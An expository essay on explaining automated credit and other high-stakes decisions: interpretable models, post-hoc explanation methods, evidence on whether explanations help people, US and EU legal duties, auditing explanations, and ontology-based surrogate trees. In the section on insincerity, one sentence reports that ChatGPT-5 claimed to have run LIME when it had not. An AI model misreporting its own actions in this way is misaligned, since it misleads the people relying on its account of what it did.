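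Rudin makes two policy proposals that do not depend on who is right about this. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Even the weaker rule would help a forum. If a bank reported that its black box was half a percentage point more accurate than a short scoring table, a regulator could ask whether the extra accuracy justified making every refusal harder to check.

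### Language models trained to be interpretable

A small decision tree cannot do the work of a large language model. Babic and colleagues suggest that a simple substitute is more likely to exist when a few quantities capture what matters in the data. Credit records plausibly meet this condition, so the objection does not show that a lender needs a language model to score loans, though it does apply if the lender wants software to read applicants' letters and business plans.

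In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the choice by making interpretability part of the training. The Guide Labs team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, and used software to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to route its output through these concepts. The model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum of separate contributions, most of which are labelled with a concept if the training works as intended. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

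Explanation methods that delete part of an input often give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Steerling-8B, however, is also trained on texts with some tokens hidden, so a deletion resembles an ordinary training example.

Adding the concepts caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed the same across a thousandfold range of computing power. With more computing power, the models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

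These results are good evidence that capable language models don't have to be trained first and explained afterwards. Steerling-8B is still not an interpretable model, because a large neural network decides which concepts are present in a text, and part of the output bypasses the named concepts. If such a model refused a loan, the applicant might learn exactly how much a concept like "unstable employment" had contributed. But she would need an attribution to find out which words in her file had triggered the concept, and someone would have to check that its name matched what the model had learned.

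### The charge of insincerity

Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because they present certain factors as the reasons for a decision without establishing that those factors produced it. They think this defeats three purposes of giving reasons: helping the recipient plan, showing a reviewer the actual grounds for the decision, and letting people judge whether blame or resentment is appropriate.

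Nicholson Price considers how insincere explanations affect the people who receive them in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* (2025), a review of the article for the journal Jotwell. A prisoner who is denied parole and hears a reason that may not be the real one does not know what to change before the next hearing. Prisoners who compare notes may also discover that they were given different rules.

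Explanations can differ from person to person and still be sincere. In the loan example, a higher income would lower the refused applicant's score by 0.7, but would lower the score of someone with low income and long tenure by only 0.2. Faithful explanations have to differ because income matters more for the refused applicant. The bank misleads people if it presents either figure as a rule for everyone.

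Insincerity also requires a speaker with motives, which LIME is not. The bank chooses the method and signs the letter, so the charge better fits a bank that writes "our reasons were" above a list of factors it has not checked. The strength of the charge depends on what the letter claims. If the bank has tested a counterfactual on its model, it can truthfully say what would have changed the decision without claiming to describe the calculation. A language model's explanation of itself is much more open to the charge. ChatGPT-5, for example, described running LIME when it had not.

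### Asking for a justification instead

Babic and colleagues propose asking whether a decision is justifiable instead of why the model made it. In their example, an algorithm places a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life with those of other patients, and would respect limits such as never considering race. A SHAP chart would not show whether his place is fair. An algorithm can also be easy to understand and still make unjustifiable decisions. If a simple, public formula worsened the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car, people who understood it would rightly trust it less.

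The proposal covers the consequences of a rule as well as the rule itself. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and then notices that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's test tends to miss illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to do this moral reasoning. They think the case for a duty to justify is strongest in sensitive decisions about scarce resources. They suggest that people could apply for a justification in less serious cases, and would not expect one for every automated trade on a stock exchange.

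A justification of this kind gives a forum a standard, which a list of factors does not. But the flu example shows that a forum cannot ignore causes, because whether the rule is acceptable depends on why the refusals are unequal. An auditor might find out why by comparing test results with later diagnoses, without examining the model's internals, but would still be investigating what happened.

A good reason that played no part in a decision can also mislead people about what would change it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but if the staff find the money, the manager will still reject the proposal.

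Forums differ in how they treat reasons supplied after a decision. Babic and colleagues take their model from appeals courts, which normally do not examine a trial judge's motives. An earlier article by Babic and Cohen cites a stricter rule for American government agencies. Under the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery*, a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. An agency that refused someone a benefit based on a black-box model's output could not satisfy that rule by supplying a better reason later.

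### The defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations do not replicate a model's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. They argue that critics hold explanations of AI to a standard that human explanations do not meet. Doctors' explanations often do not match how they reached a diagnosis, but patients still rely on them. Scientific models also simplify and are still informative. Hatherley and colleagues claim that post-hoc explanations help doctors understand how the system behaves, make more accurate decisions, and justify those decisions.

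The first benefit is functional understanding, which means knowing how outputs respond to inputs without knowing the mechanism. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change. The benefit probably depends on the method. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, but language models' self-explanations helped other models make such predictions.

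Post-hoc explanations are less clearly useful for justifying reliance on a system. Hatherley and colleagues want doctors to combine them with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. As they acknowledge in discussing the black box problem, that information could by itself justify relying on the system. A heat map adds little if it would have looked the same for another diagnosis. They also mention a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models.

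The comparison with human explanations leaves out that people can be held accountable for the explanations they give. A patient can ask a doctor follow-up questions, and a medical board can discipline a doctor who gives false reasons. Neither is possible with a heat map, so a doctor who relies on one has to be able to answer for it.

### Whether explanations make people more accurate

The claim about accuracy has the most direct evidence. Hatherley and colleagues rely on a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output, because they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

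That result is among the more favourable ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of how often people chose correctly between options. The effects are standardised, so an effect of 1 is a difference of one standard deviation between the groups.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
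| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's prediction. An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them, if scores follow a normal distribution. The true effect may be smaller. Explanations added 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar examples.

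Studies of specialists are consistent with this. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

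*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a larger gain. Across 76 dermatologists, average accuracy rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% when explanations were added, a standardised effect of 0.29. But only 34 of them improved, and 20 did worse. The same dermatologists worked under both conditions. Haag excluded studies with this design from the meta-analysis because practice in one condition can affect results in the other.

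### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

If explanations make people trust every output more, they will help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, and the two effects may nearly cancel out in an average. The harm matters more for accountability, because a person who checks an AI's decisions is there to catch the wrong ones.

In a skin diagnosis study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from moles, and 153 primary care doctors had to distinguish between four skin conditions, according to TechFeed. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* lists the kinds of help the study compared: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heat map, and a language model's explanation in plain words.

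DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, the language model's explanations improved the public's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the bare prediction did. When the AI was wrong, the explanations reduced accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the bare prediction. The explanations, even deliberately poor ones, also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

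The doctors were harder to sway. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% when the AI's prediction came with a language model's explanation and by 25.8% when it came without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. DHInsights also reports that the explanations made the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Similarly, in two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who had received an explanation of an AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and then handed tasks to the AI more often and more effectively.

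Even experts can rely too much on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, especially when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

Incorrect explanations can harm people's performance even when the AI's answer is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings. Some received correct advice with incorrect explanations. They performed worse both while using the AI and when they later classified buildings by themselves, because they had learned bad rules. These explanations were wrong about architecture, which is different from being wrong about the model. People could also learn a bad rule from an explanation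 that faithfully describes a model's use of it.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's, making them wait 30 seconds, or showing them several competing explanations. These measures are sensible in a clinic, where the hospital can control how the doctor works, but a bank can't control how an applicant reads a refusal letter.

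### Deciding and contesting

The participants in these experiments received advice and had to decide whether to follow it. A refused loan applicant faces a decision the bank has already made, and she needs to find a mistake or a bad reason and show it to someone who can reverse the decision. An explanation could help her without improving a loan officer's average accuracy, for instance by revealing that her file contains another person's default. A heat map that helps radiologists find lesions, on the other hand, may give a patient nothing to use in a complaint.

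The members of the public in the skin study are the closest match to the applicant. If applicants react as they did, a fluent explanation of a wrong refusal could persuade some of them not to appeal. But the participants were judging photographs in a field they knew little about, with nothing at stake. The applicant has a strong interest in the outcome and knows her own income, job and payment history better than the bank does. She can check a factual claim about her file, but she is no better placed than the participants were to judge a claim about how much each fact should count.

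A short explanation of a COMPAS score can leave out most of what a defendant would need to check. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. Rudin calculates that if they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their record. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with 5% for a scoring table with five entries. A defendant who receives only the five most important factors cannot spot a mistake in the others. The completed questionnaire would let her find it, and the formula would let her show whether it changed her score. Rudin believes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the obstacle is secrecy rather than complexity.

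Sometimes the best objection to a model is that it leaves out a relevant factor. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account separately, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. They would not learn it from a list of the factors that counted most, because the list would not include a factor the model never received. Anyone who could read the whole model would see the gap, including a defendant whose offence was minor.

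## What the law requires, and who chooses and checks the explanation

An applicant who is refused credit rarely sees the whole model. The explanation she receives depends mostly on the law and on how the lender chooses to comply with it. Three legal duties matter most for credit decisions.

| Duty | Decisions covered | Who must explain | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 (United States) | Refusals of credit and similar adverse decisions, however the lender made them | The lender | The specific, principal reasons |
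| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation in charge of processing the data | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides | The organisation using the system | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

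### Specific reasons for refusing credit

When an American lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to give the applicant its reasons in writing or tell her how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that she fell short of its internal standards or its passing score.

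The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as with "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

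The duty also applies when a lender uses both a model and a loan officer to make decisions. If the model refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from the model. If she passes the model but the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses her after reviewing her file, the lender must draw its reasons from both.

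Regulation B therefore requires faithful reasons, but not a justification or any evidence that would let the applicant check the reasons. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes the regulation as a duty to provide local post-hoc explanations, and says it also rules out any black box whose main factors nobody can isolate. The claim about black boxes seems right, but the description of the duty is too narrow, because a lender that uses a short points table can read the reasons straight off the table and needs no separate explanation method.

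A SHAP list could satisfy Regulation B, but it is not guaranteed to. The CFPB accepts comparisons with applicants who just passed or with all applicants, as well as any other method that gives substantially similar results. In the loan example, comparing the applicant with approved people who also have low incomes produces a notice that lists only her time in the job, even though the lender would have approved her if her income had been higher. The lender would have used a comparison that the CFPB accepts but arguably omitted a principal reason. Listing both income and time in the job would avoid this problem.

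A counterfactual is less suitable as the only reason a lender gives, because the smallest change that reverses a decision may not involve the factor that mattered most. Suppose an applicant with two recent defaults narrowly misses the threshold. The lender could truthfully tell her that another 50 dollars of monthly income would have been enough, but a notice that mentioned only income would omit the defaults, which lowered her score far more. Lenders could include counterfactuals alongside the principal reasons.

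The duty still applies in late 2026, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on complex algorithms. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (CFPB, 2022) had told lenders that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that tick a reason on a sample form when it is not the real one.

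The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents in total. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* adds that the CFPB did not question the documents' content or analysis in its withdrawal notice. The circulars mostly applied the regulation to new technology, so a lender that can't give accurate reasons is probably still breaking the law, though an applicant can no longer cite current guidance that says so. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026, but its content is so similar to the 2022 circular's that this may be a mistaken reference to the older document.

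Regulation B used to recognise the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if the lender had not intended them. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a new rule eliminated this test from 21 July 2026. Statistics showing that a lender refuses one group more often now count for less under the regulation, so it may matter more to find out why the lender refused a particular person.

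### Meaningful information about automated decisions

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding by itself. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues concluded that there was no general right to an explanation, and expected the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would have to settle what the GDPR requires.

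The CJEU did so in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK, as the court calls her, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the assessment, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

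There were also signs that the company's information was untrue. It showed CK to have a very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

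The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to produce the result. They need to know the reasons for the decision to properly use their right to contest it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation.

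The word "actually" amounts to a requirement of faithfulness, so a sensible reason that played no part in the decision would not satisfy it. A company could meet the requirement to be concise and still let CK verify her score, as the expert's list was meant to do, by sending a readable explanation together with the formula and the values behind it. If the company objects that these are trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine them in private, a procedure that the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises. CK would then have to trust that check instead of making her own.

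A SHAP list alone probably falls short of this standard. It shows which data counted and roughly how much, but not how the company turned them into a score or how the score led to a refusal. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting also described how much each factor counted, and it did not meet the standard. A SHAP list would be more likely to meet it if the company also described the scoring procedure in plain language and explained which people it had compared the applicant with.

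Counterfactuals fare better, because the judgment suggests that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed something close to this, though the judgment seems to call for more than one convenient example. The loan applicant would need to hear that either a higher income or a longer tenure would have led to approval. A counterfactual also doesn't reveal which other data the company used, so sending nothing else would be risky for a lender.

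The GDPR right is in force. The European Commission presented two linked packages in November 2025. One became this year's amendment of the AI Act, and the other would change the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The system's use must be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such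 a right, so it should matter most when a loan officer makes the decision using the system's score.

Neither a SHAP list nor a counterfactual explains the system's role in the decision. To understand that role, the applicant would need to know whether the officer could overrule the score and what else the officer considered. If the officer simply followed the score, a SHAP list might supply some of the main elements of the decision. But if the officer refused her because of something she said in an interview, even a faithful list of what influenced the score would mislead her about the refusal. A counterfactual has the same weakness, because a better score might not have changed the officer's mind.

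It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and according to the National Law Review, the rules for high-risk systems of this type, including credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 has not moved. On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk has been postponed, so a bank could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027. An applicant who wants an explanation before then would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

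### The provider's interests and choices

All three duties leave the choice of explanation method largely to the organisation that has to explain itself. Bordt and colleagues argue that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for many of the situations lawmakers have in mind. They distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts. A company developing a skin cancer detector and the doctors who will use it both want the most informative explanation available. But a bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to choose one that gives her few grounds to do so.

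The bank can influence the explanation without lying, because it selects the model, the explanation method, the settings and the reference group. The choice of reference group can shift almost the whole attribution from one feature to another. Each choice may be reasonable by itself. Bordt and colleagues illustrated this freedom using German loan data with 20 features, where they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a simpler statistical model, even when both models had made the same decision about the person.

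The choice of model can determine whether a short counterfactual exists. Bordt and colleagues compared two models with similarly low error rates on data about breast tumours. They found many counterfactuals that changed a single feature for the first model, but none for the second. An examiner who thought the second model's explanations unhelpful would struggle to show that the company should have used the first.

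Explanations may not reveal whether a model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained one tumour classifier on the real diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so nobody can call one plausible explanation more correct than another. This is fair for attributions, but less convincing for a tested counterfactual or a proof that certain facts guarantee a refusal, because neither depends on a reference group. With either of these, the lender chooses only which of several true statements to give the applicant.

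Regulators could fix some of these choices in advance instead of leaving them to the provider. They might specify one reference group for all refusal notices, or require lenders to report every single change that would have led to approval. Regulation B does this to a small extent by naming two acceptable comparisons, but the lender can still choose between them after seeing which reasons each produces.

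Lenders' and applicants' interests also overlap to some extent. A bank earns money from people who repay, so it has a commercial reason to give accurate advice to someone who could soon qualify. Their interests conflict most when the real reason for a decision is unlawful, embarrassing or a mistake, which is also when a forum most needs the truth. Bordt and colleagues add that people have less incentive to explain themselves honestly in a single exchange than in a long relationship. A bank may deal with an applicant only once, but its regulator supervises it for years, so it has more to lose if it is caught misleading the regulator.

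### Checking explanations from outside

If the provider's explanation can't be trusted, someone has to check it. Applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they receive, or give them to a consumer group, to look for contradictions. If two people have nearly identical files and the lender tells one that her low income led to the refusal, it should not have approved the other on the same income unless they differed in some relevant way.

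*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies this kind of check. The auditor sees a collection of cases, with the model's decision on each and the explanation given for it, and tries to establish whether the explanations match the model's behaviour. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many cases the auditor needs. The number depends heavily on the explanations' locality, meaning how small a part of the population each one covers. With many features, that part can be so small that the auditor would need an impractical number of cases.

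Suppose a lender explains a refusal with a rule that is meant to hold for everyone similar to the applicant, but the rule is wrong for 10% of those people. An auditor who sees the decisions on $n$ of them will miss every error with probability $0.9^n$. This falls below 5% at $n=29$, so an auditor who sees the decisions on 29 similar people has at least a 95% chance of finding an error.

Finding 29 similar people is difficult. Say the model has 20 features and "similar" means being on the same side of the median as the applicant on each one. If the features are independent, only one person in $2^{20}$, or about a million, qualifies, so the auditor would need around 30 million applications to find 29. Real features are correlated, which makes similar people easier to find, but many explanations apply to a much narrower neighbourhood than this. An applicant usually isn't told what neighbourhood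 her explanation covers, so she couldn't say who counts as similar.

The Vienna expert's proposal for verifying CK's score has the same limitation. A year's list of other people's scores could reveal an inconsistency if someone with almost the same data had a very different score. If nobody on the list closely resembled her, it would reveal little and still disclose information about other people. The formula and her own values would allow a more direct check, because anyone could use them to recalculate her score and compare the results.

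Access to the model removes most of the difficulty, because an auditor can submit invented but realistic applications instead of waiting for similar people to apply for loans. In the example above, the auditor could write 29 suitable files and have the model score them. A single query is enough to confirm a counterfactual. To check a SHAP list, the auditor also needs the reference group and the settings, since otherwise nobody could tell an error in the list from a different choice of comparison. When a decision has to follow written law, as with welfare benefits, a checker can also compare the stated reasons with the statute.

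Bordt and colleagues conclude that even the most basic check of an explanation requires querying the model, and that an examiner who can do that might as well test the model directly. For instance, the examiner could look for discrimination by comparing the model's decisions across groups using independent data. Bordt and colleagues advise the examiner to ignore the provider's explanations altogether, because the provider has no interest in supplying ones that reveal discrimination.

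This is good advice for an examiner who wants to know whether a model is lawful, but explanations can still be useful once someone has access. The examiner must decide which of thousands of refusals to investigate, and applicants' complaints are one way to identify them. An explanation also commits the lender to a claim. If a regulator reruns a file and finds that the reason in the letter made no difference to the result, the false letter is evidence against the lender. In CK's case, the Vienna court doubted the company's account because it didn't match her actual rating.

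Bordt and colleagues consider an examiner with full access to the source code and training data. The examiner could detect a badly implemented explanation method and could retrain the model with other settings. But someone who merely preferred a different model or data set would find it hard to prove that the company's choice was wrong, and the work would take considerable staff and money. Data protection authorities already have the legal power to demand all the information they need for their tasks, but they may not have the staff and money to use it on individual refusals.

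### When the explainer doesn't hold the evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the lender owns the model, but many organisations buy scores or software from someone else. The organisation that must explain a decision may then be unable to do so. In CK's case, the phone operator refused the contract, but only Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had calculated the score. Conversely, a scoring company may not know what score its customer requires or what else the customer considers.

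EU law deals with part of this problem by treating some scores as decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU ruled in a 2023 case on the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The right to an explanation then applies to the agency, which holds the formula. That helps the applicant understand her score, but she may still have to ask the other company why it was too low.

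American law puts the duty on the lender. A JD Supra article on the 2022 circular explained that lenders using third-party models still have to comply, and the circular rejected a lender's failure to understand its own methods as a defence. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score it used, or five in some cases. Under the CFPB's interpretation, passing on these factors from the scoring company does not satisfy the separate duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. If the lender also considered the applicant's income and the size of the loan, a list of what lowered her credit score could miss the main reason.

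The AI Act similarly places the duty to explain on the organisation using the system (Article 86), while requiring the supplier to make the system transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output (Article 13). Article 13 has been postponed. If Article 86 already applies, a bank could have to give its customers explanations for more than a year before its supplier has to provide the information needed to produce them.

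Contracts can close some of this gap. A bank could refuse to buy a model unless the supplier lets it run test cases, discloses the reference group used to calculate any attributions, and cooperates with regulators. A large bank can probably insist on such terms, but a small lender choosing among a few suppliers may have to accept whatever they offer.

Someone also has to keep the records needed to check the explanation. Rerunning a refusal requires the application exactly as the model received it, the version of the model in use that day and the threshold. If the lender sent a SHAP list, checking it also requires the reference data and settings. Lenders retrain their models, so by the time an applicant complains, the current version may give her a different score for reasons unrelated to the original decision. Her application form and the letter giving the reasons are not enough to establish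 whether those reasons were true.

The delay can last years. The Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had already done enough. CK had to sue again. In February 2025, more than five years after the first judgment, the CJEU ruled on what the company had to tell her, but the case still had to go back to the court in Vienna.

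## Ontologies used to put a black box's decision into words

Even a lender that keeps every record has to explain its decisions in words that applicants understand. An accurate list of a model's inputs may mean little to an applicant, because the inputs often have database names and codes. An ontology can supply more familiar concepts and define how they relate to the inputs. In the simplest arrangement, the black box still makes the decisions and the ontology only helps describe them.

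### How a reasoner reaches a conclusion

An ontology usually has two parts. The TBox (terminological box) contains general statements about a domain, and the ABox (assertional box) contains facts about particular people and things. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives the example of a university. The TBox includes the statements that every professor is a researcher and that every researcher is a person with a PhD. The ABox includes the fact that Mike is a professor. A reasoner, the program that derives what follows from such statements, can infer that Mike has a PhD even though nobody entered that fact.

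An ontology reasoner starts with general statements, which someone has to supply. *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (Ghidalia, Bertaux and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with machine learning, which goes from individual cases to a general pattern.

A reasoner's conclusions can come with an explanation. Suppose a lender's ontology contains four statements:

1. Anyone with a recent default is a high-risk borrower. (TBox)
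2. No high-risk borrower qualifies for an unsecured loan. (TBox)
3. The applicant has a recent default. (ABox)
4. The applicant is a high-risk borrower. (ABox)

The fourth statement might come from a credit agency that put her in this category for its own reasons. The reasoner infers that she doesn't qualify for an unsecured loan, and she asks why.

One answer is a supporting axiom set, which specialists call a justification. Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, defines it as a set $M$ of the ontology's statements that meets two conditions. The conclusion $c$ must follow from $M$, and it must not follow from any smaller part of $M$:

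$$M \models c, \qquad M' \not\models c \ \text{ for every } M' \subsetneq M$$

As with abductive explanations of neural networks, a program can find such a set by removing one statement at a time and putting it back if the conclusion no longer follows. In this example the procedure goes as follows:

| Statement removed | Statements left | Does the conclusion follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 1 stays out |
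| 2 | 3, 4 | No | 2 goes back |
| 3 | 2, 4 | Yes | 3 stays out |
| 4 | 2 | No | 4 goes back |

The explanation consists of statements 2 and 4: she is a high-risk borrower, and no high-risk borrower qualifies. If the program goes through the statements in the opposite order, it removes statement 4 first and keeps 1, 2 and 3, which give her default as the reason for the refusal. Both sets are minimal, even though one is longer, because removing any statement from either set would leave the refusal unexplained.

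If the applicant receives only the longer set, she could prove that she never defaulted and still be refused, like the family in the public housing example. Peñaloza recommends trying to compute every set, but this can take a lot of computation. Finding one set takes one test per statement, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology.

A supporting axiom set proves that the conclusion follows from the lender's statements, but it doesn't necessarily show which statements the reasoner used. Peñaloza describes modified reasoners that trace those statements as they work, though finding every supporting set this way requires switching off important shortcuts.

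In this example the ontology itself produces the refusal. When a black box makes the decision, a reasoner can still derive facts about the applicant, but those derivations don't show how the black box computed her score.

### A surrogate tree that prefers general concepts

TREPAN, which imitates a neural network with a decision tree, picks its questions by how well they separate the network's decisions. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, modified it to prefer questions about more general concepts, which they expected people to understand more easily. The modified method multiplies each feature's usual score, its information gain $IG$, by a factor that depends on the feature's place in an ontology:

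$$IG'(X)=\frac{\log |\mathrm{sub}(X)|}{\log |\mathrm{sub}(T)|}\; IG(X)$$

Here $|\mathrm{sub}(X)|$ is the number of concepts that fall under $X$, counting $X$ itself and an empty concept, and $|\mathrm{sub}(T)|$ is the number of concepts in the whole ontology. A feature that isn't in the ontology scores zero.

Confalonieri and colleagues print an excerpt from a loan ontology with 13 concepts. "Loan applicant" has no subtypes, so its count is 2, and a feature with that count would keep 27% of its information gain. "Gender" has the subtypes "male" and "female", so its count is 4 and it keeps 54%. A feature without subtypes therefore has to be twice as informative as gender to be chosen over it. Gender's advantage comes entirely from the ontology. If its author had listed four kinds of marital status and no kinds of gender, marital status would have had the advantage.

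*Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021), a later and longer study, shows the effect in a pair of small loan trees. The tree built with the ontology splits on gender first, because gender is a more general concept than being married or self-employed. Credit history and education can't appear in the tree because the ontology has no concepts for them, so the tree would not show it if the network relied heavily on credit history.

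For the 2021 study, 63 volunteers used trees from both methods, which imitated one network that decided on loans or another that predicted heart disease. The volunteers didn't know which trees used an ontology. They did better with the ones that did:

| Task | TREPAN | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tree to decide a given case | 87% correct, 43 seconds | 94% correct, 24 seconds |
| Judge whether a certain fact can affect the outcome | 78% correct, 28 seconds | 90% correct, 21 seconds |
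| Find an action that would change the decision | 49% correct, 117 seconds | 67% correct, 58 seconds |

In a fourth task, the volunteers compared trees of the same size side by side and generally found the ones built with an ontology easier to understand. Those trees were slightly simpler, but the advantage remained after the researchers allowed for this.

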